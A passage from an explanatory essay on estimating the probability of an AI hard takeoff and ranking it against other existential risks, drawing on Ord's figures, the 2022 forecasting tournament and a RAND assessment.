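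Evidence can even create disagreement. Imagine that all three members start at 33% and then learn that Anthropic has removed the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's report. One thinks a company would do this to hide very fast progress and doubles the odds. Another thinks it would do this to hide a slowdown and halves them. The third thinks the removal is uninformative and stays at 33%. Their estimates now range from 20% to 50%. Philosophers call this widening dilation, and some see it as a flaw in the theory, but here it seems to describe fairly how secrecy affects outsiders' estimates.

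The range has to exclude some probabilities, though. If someone expresses total ignorance by putting the probability of a hard takeoff anywhere from 0 to 100%, no evidence can ever narrow that range. A starting probability of exactly 0 or 100% stays the same whatever the evidence, and the probabilities in between still fill the rest of the range after every update.

Decisions are also harder without a single number, because the committee may disagree. The philosopher Adam Elga gave an example with two bets on a coin that might be biased in either direction. One bet wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Some members would expect to lose money on each bet, so the committee might turn down both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of 5. Philosophers disagree about whether this shows that beliefs should be precise or only that the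 committee needs a better decision rule. In practice, it is a good reason to judge policies together. Otherwise, a government could end up with no plan because it rejected one for a fast takeoff on the grounds that takeoff might be slow, and one for a slow takeoff on the grounds that it might be fast.

### Decisions that need only a threshold

For many decisions, the committee only needs to agree on whether the probability is above or below some threshold. If a measure costs C and would prevent a fraction f of a loss L, it is worth its cost when the probability of the loss is greater than C ÷ (f × L).

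Suppose a programme of secure software, outside monitoring and spare vaccine capacity costs $10 billion. If a hard takeoff would do $10 trillion of damage on average, and the programme would prevent a tenth of it, the programme is worth its cost when the probability of a hard takeoff is above 1%. The damage figure is very low for something that might end humanity, so this calculation favours the sceptic. In the scientist's table, the probability falls below 1% only when both inputs are low. She can support the programme without knowing whether the true figure is 2% or 12%.

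If a ban on advanced AI cost $5 trillion in lost benefits and prevented 90% of the same damage, the threshold would be 56%, far above anything in the table. If the loss were a hundred times as large, the threshold would fall to 0.56%. The argument then depends mostly on how people value the loss and whether a ban would work, and a better estimate of the takeoff would do little to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would backfire, which would make f negative, and then no probability would be high enough to justify a ban.

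Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide to the probability at which people should start to take AI risk seriously. Aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and even the scientist's lowest estimate for catastrophe is thousands of times higher than that. But people can take a risk seriously without banning anything.

Price seems to put the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor seem to put it on people who want to restrict AI. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Both are right because the more harmful mistake is different in each case. Monitoring AI companies is more like admitting a patient for tests, and banning their work is more like a conviction.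 Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including negligible ones, and much of the scientist's programme would qualify.

Waiting for better evidence can also leave too little time to respond. In the example from Li and colleagues with 4.5-month doublings, even the ideal observer needs about nine doublings to tell an explosion from steady growth with a 5% chance of error, by which time only about seven weeks of an expected 19 months remain on average. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes a year to prepare would have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months, which in this example is before the explosion begins.

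## Whether existential risks can be ranked against each other

A government can't spend the same money on preparing for a hard takeoff and on vaccines or telescopes that look for asteroids, so it would want to know whether Goertzel was right to think some other dangers were more definite. It may be impossible to tell, because asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI threaten people in such different ways that their probabilities can look comparable while measuring different things.

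### Where the published numbers come from

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. They then rated ten methods of producing such estimates, including a few that nobody had yet used for existential risks. They asked how well each method uses the limited evidence (rigour), how well it deals with what nobody knows (uncertainty), whether a small research group could apply it (accessibility), and whether the results help people choose policies (utility). These are their ratings for five of the methods:

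| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model based on past events | low | low | high | low | asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics |
| Large scientific model, adapted | high | high | very low | high | asteroids, climate, pandemics |
| One person's judgement | low to medium | very low | high | low | asteroids, climate, nuclear war |
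| Average of an expert survey | medium | low | medium | low | AI, nuclear war |
| Structured discussion among experts | medium to high | medium | low | medium | pandemics, nuclear war |

All ten methods rated low on at least one criterion, and the best ones are hard to use. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), Baum replied that researchers also need to know when a careful estimate is worth the effort. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and his co-authors accepted Baum's point that the easier methods tend to be less rigorous.

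Existential risks are hard to rank against each other because researchers use different methods for different hazards. Craters and telescope observations provide a record of asteroids, so *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report for the US government, could give a rate for each size. An asteroid about 30 metres wide, enough to devastate a city, hits Earth roughly once a century. One about three kilometres wide, which would cause devastation worldwide, hits roughly every 10 million years.

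AI has no record comparable to the craters left by past asteroid impacts. Every source on AI that Beard and colleagues found relied at least partly on opinion, without direct support from data or a model. A table that lists AI next to asteroids therefore compares a guess with an estimate based on physical evidence.

### One laboratory risk, two answers

Historical data don't guarantee agreement either. Some virologists make influenza viruses spread more easily to study them, and other scientists worry that one could escape and start a pandemic. The usual model multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker gets infected by the chance that the laboratory's safeguards then fail. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used this model, and so did Ron Fouchier, but Beard and colleagues report that the two results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

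If one estimate were one in a thousand, the other would be less than one in ten billion. That difference could move a danger from the top of a ranking to the bottom. The disagreement was partly about how to interpret the record of past accidents, which Fouchier argued is a poor guide because safety standards have improved.

Estimates of the probability of nuclear war also vary widely. Willis and colleagues found figures for this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. Martin Hellman, an analyst of nuclear deterrence, openly chose his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. Another researcher compared estimates for an extreme solar storm and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

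### Disasters missing from the record

Disasters that would have killed everyone can't appear in human history, because nobody would be here to study it. If a certain disaster had wiped out all complex life on 900 of a thousand planets like Earth, historians would exist only on the other hundred, and they would all find no such disaster in their planet's past. Surviving historians would find the same thing if the disaster had struck only one planet.

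Researchers call this survivorship effect the anthropic shadow, and Beard and colleagues say most estimates ignore it. The effect makes humanity's long survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. It is smaller for asteroids, because small impacts leave craters that researchers can count, without wiping out humanity.

Short records can also mislead simply because a rare event may not appear in them. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.4% a year, a century of observations has a 67% chance of containing no hits. Counting the asteroids that narrowly missed gives a better estimate.

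The same applies to nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine captain ordered a nuclear strike on American ships and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to approve it, as the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours recounts in *The case for reducing existential risks*. President Kennedy later put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at "between one in three and even". Counting only actual nuclear exchanges would leave the crisis out. A hard takeoff has neither past cases nor agreed near misses, so this method can't be applied to it yet.

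### Severity, time span and tangled causes

Estimates also differ in what they count as a disaster and in the period they cover. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2019) uses "global catastrophe" to mean the collapse of modern civilisation, while other researchers focus on human extinction. Congress asked for an assessment of the next 30 years, but the best-known ranking, in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), covers a century.

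These choices can reverse a ranking. Willis and colleagues estimate that a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years, which is roughly a 0.7% chance per century. Ord gives only a 0.01% chance of an existential catastrophe from one, which implies that about one such eruption in 70 would permanently ruin humanity's future. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%. Comparing that figure with the chance of an eruption would rank supervolcanoes about seven times higher than nuclear war, while using Ord's figures for both would put them at a tenth of the risk.

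Many disasters would have more than one cause. A volcanic winter might ruin harvests, the food shortage might start a war, and the war might turn nuclear. A table that lists each hazard separately could count this disaster under volcanoes, nuclear war, both or neither. Beard and colleagues describe a global catastrophe as a combination of a triggering event, a collapse that spreads the damage and a failure to respond. They recommend models that track these connections, but when they wrote, nobody had used one to study existential risk directly.

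The odds also depend on how hard people work on a danger, and most estimates assume that this effort will stay about the same. Beard and colleagues suspect that this assumption usually makes future risks look too high, because it leaves out new technology and better government. But economic development can also make global systems more fragile, in which case the assumption makes the risks look too low.

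### Ord's ranking

Ord ranked the dangers anyway. These are his main estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years, as 80,000 Hours reproduces them:

| Cause | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
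| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed how four of these risks had changed. Climate risk was down, partly because people's actions had steered emissions away from the worst scenario. Scientists had also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme warming look less likely. This second improvement came from learning that the danger had been smaller than feared all along.

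Ord thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire, and the largest private funder of work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. For pandemics and AI, he saw some changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it. Companies were racing each other to build AI, but governments had started to take the danger seriously. The leading systems had also become language models, which learn about human values from what people write and don't have to act as agents. That they don't have to act as agents is less reassuring now that companies use them as agents to do research.

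Ord gave no new numbers, because his original estimates were rounded, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and no risk had changed by that much. A ranking this coarse can miss a serious change. For example, if the true risk from nuclear war doubled, it would still round to 1 in 1,000.

### How precise the ranking is

Ord warned against treating his figures as objective or precise, and said each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA found even this surprisingly confident and thought some of the figures could be wrong by orders of magnitude. A reader suggested that the factor of three came from rounding, since rounding a number to the nearest power of ten can change it by a factor of about 3.2 at most. Rounding might explain the factor of three, but it doesn't show that Ord chose the right power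 of ten.

If Ord's margin of error is right, the risk from AI could be from 3% to 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics from 1% to 10%. These ranges overlap, so it is uncertain which of the two is larger. The risk from nuclear war would be at most 0.3%, well below even the low end of the range for AI.

Other estimates change the order. *Critical review of The Precipice* disputes Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics. Its author puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000, in a list of estimates that Hadshar compiled with the organisers of a forecasting tournament. If Ord's other figures stayed the same, AI would fall from first place to below supervolcanoes. Ord's estimate covers existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 20,000-fold difference.

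80,000 Hours also warns that selection bias probably pushes figures like Ord's upwards, as it may with other forecasts of AI risk.

### The same people judge every risk

If one person estimates the risk from AI and another the risk from nuclear war, which risk looks larger may depend mostly on who is more pessimistic. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 reduced this problem by asking the same people about many risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade each other from June to October, with money for those who did well. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general.

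Since nobody could check forecasts for 2100, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These are the superforecasters' median answers for 2100, which Hadshar reports:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
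| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Non-human causes such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought AI was just over half as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, but five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates roughly explains why. They seem to have thought that nearly one in five AI catastrophes would kill almost everyone, compared with about one in 50 nuclear catastrophes.

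The order also depends on the date. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.001% from nuclear war and 0.0001% from AI. For extinction by 2050, they ranked AI higher, at 0.03% against 0.01%. The same forecasts could therefore lead a government planning for the next few years to put nuclear war first, and one planning for the century to put AI first.

The AI experts were much more worried about AI, giving it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. A commenter on the Institute's announcement gives the nuclear experts' figure for extinction through nuclear war as 0.55%. Both extinction figures are around eight times the superforecasters', but the ratio between the two risks is similar. The experts' figure for AI is 5.5 times the one for nuclear war, and the superforecasters' is 5.1 times. The match could be a coincidence, since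 different experts answered for each risk, but groups can evidently disagree about the size of risks and still rank them in the same order.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave higher risk estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Some of the disagreement about AI therefore reflects different views of danger in general, which distort the ranking of risks less than the individual estimates.

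Hadshar's claim that Ord and the superforecasters agree about the ratios between risks is only partly true. Both rank AI first and nuclear war above natural hazards. But Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at five times. Ord also considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

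Their pathogen figures came from a separate survey after the tournament because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Those answers didn't go through months of discussion, so they are the least dependable part of the comparison.

### Why the tournament didn't settle the order

The tournament resembled the structured exercise that Beard and colleagues had recommended for AI two years earlier, in place of another loose survey. But discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may have looked for evidence that supported their existing views, since nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else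 was.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median for extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Skill at such predictions may be a sign of good judgement, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

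The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the Institute's staff thought tournament participants would be less affected, though nobody had tested this. Researchers usually state the risk from asteroids as odds and the risk from AI as a percentage, so a ranking that combines published figures could put AI too high because of the difference in format alone.

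### RAND's assessment without a ranking

In 2024, Willis and colleagues published the assessment that Congress had required in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. They covered AI, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but declined to rank them by probability. They argued that the evidence was too thin for several of the risks, and that the causes differed so much that a ranking "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

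They described how each disaster would unfold, how good the evidence was, and what people could do at each stage. They also charted the hazards by how much of the world each would affect and how well people understand each one. This is more useful than a bare number for someone designing a response, but less useful for someone dividing a budget, who still has to decide how much to spend on each hazard.

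They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little evidence of any kind about it. They thought AI could make existing dangers worse and might eventually leave people without control over their future. But they judged the evidence inadequate to suggest that AI would cause a global catastrophe within the 30 years they considered. Their summary of possible measures leaves out recovery from an AI disaster because they couldn't say what one would look like.

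This statement is about the evidence and does not imply a low probability. Willis and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, explaining that low confidence in an estimate means it could easily change in either direction. They wrote before METR measured the pace of research at Anthropic, though that measurement provides very little evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

### When a rough order is enough

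A ranking of risks can hold despite large errors if the estimates are far enough apart. Suppose each of Ord's figures has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong by more than a factor of ten, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. AI would then have a 92% chance of belonging above nuclear war, but only a 63% chance of belonging above engineered pandemics.

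With the superforecasters' extinction figures, the chance that AI belongs above nuclear war falls to 69%. So it is reasonable to rank AI and engineered pandemics above asteroids, but much less reasonable to argue about the order of the top few risks. This assumes errors of around a factor of ten. If the errors were as large as the one in the influenza dispute, almost none of the ranking would hold.

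Deciding where to spend money on existential risks takes more than a ranking by probability, even a perfect one. 80,000 Hours judges problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easy it is to make progress on them. Suppose danger A has a 1% chance of ending civilisation, and another billion dollars would cut that chance by a hundredth. Danger B has a 0.1% chance, but the same money would cut it by a fifth. Spending the money on A lowers the total risk by 0.01 percentage points, while spending it on B lowers the risk by 0.02, so B is the better choice even though it is ten times less likely.

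Ord thinks a supervolcano is 100 times as likely as an asteroid to cause an existential catastrophe. But Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent an eruption, whereas people might be able to deflect an asteroid if they spot it early enough. Money spent on prevention may therefore do more good against asteroids.

The tournament's participants made a similar distinction. The organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers, and how they would divide $50 billion if the world were spending nothing on these dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share of the $10,000 and of the researchers' time, even though the superforecasters considered nuclear war the more likely catastrophe. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest. Hadshar suggests they thought AI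 was short of money at the time but didn't need the biggest budget overall.

### Where a hard takeoff would come

None of these rankings lists a hard takeoff as a separate risk. Ord lists "unaligned" AI, and MichaelA points out that Ord never says exactly what this covers. It might or might not include AI that faithfully serves a dictator, or a gradual transfer of power to machines. A hard takeoff could lead to such a dictatorship, but it is the opposite of a gradual transfer.

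How a hard takeoff compares with other dangers depends on its share of the total risk from AI. In the scientist's example, hard takeoffs had a 1.5% chance of ending in catastrophe and slower intelligence explosions had a 4.5% chance, so hard takeoffs supplied a quarter of the total. This table applies that share and three others to the published figures for AI:

| Share of AI risk from hard takeoffs | Using Ord's figure for AI | Using the superforecasters' figure for extinction |
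|---|---|---|
| Half | 5%, above engineered pandemics | 0.19%, above nuclear war |
| A quarter | 2.5%, just below engineered pandemics | 0.095%, just above nuclear war |
| A tenth | 1%, above nuclear war | 0.038%, below nuclear war |
| A hundredth | 0.1%, level with nuclear war | 0.0038%, below natural hazards |

By Ord's figures, a hard takeoff is at least as great a risk as nuclear war if it accounts for at least a hundredth of the risk from AI; by the superforecasters' figures, it must account for almost a fifth. Ranking AI high is therefore weak support for ranking a hard takeoff high, especially for a reader who expects most AI disasters to develop slowly.

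The superforecasters' figures are also old. They stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress. A follow-up survey partly corrects for this by asking about human extinction on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who replied gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The new question didn't name AI as the cause, but AI presumably accounts for most of the increase. For anyone who now expects such AI within a few years, something closer to 1% is a better starting point, and that is well above the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war.

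### How AI changes the other risks

AI also affects the other risks in the table. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a framework for policymakers, warns that AI is worsening existing dangers, including cyberattacks and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The RAND assessment explains how this could happen with nuclear war. A faulty AI system might wrongly warn a commander of incoming enemy missiles. A country whose AI seemed able to find all of an enemy's hidden missiles might be tempted to strike first, even if the AI was wrong. Willis and colleagues thought these human mistakes were much more likely than an AI launching a weapon by itself. Most tables would list the resulting war under "nuclear" and so understate the risk from AI.

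AI makes it easier to get knowledge that could be used to cause a pandemic. Researchers reversed the aim of a drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxic molecules, and it produced designs for new chemical weapons. They said others could easily repeat this, though making the substances would still take skill and equipment. Language models could let more people try something similar with a virus.

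AI can also reduce these dangers. Willis and colleagues expect it to help people detect and limit pandemics, asteroid strikes and climate change. They therefore recommend looking at net risk, which is a technology's dangers minus its benefits. Asteroids and volcanoes bring no benefits, so this subtraction applies only to risks that people create.

Whether AI could lower total risk depends heavily on whose estimates one uses. Ord's estimates imply roughly an 8% chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, so even if AI eliminated all of that risk, the reduction would be smaller than the 10% risk from AI itself. The superforecasters' estimates imply about a 0.6% chance of extinction from other causes, compared with 0.38% from AI, so AI could in principle prevent more risk than it adds.

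A hard takeoff would make the favourable case harder to achieve, because the new dangers could arrive years before people built the defences that AI designed.
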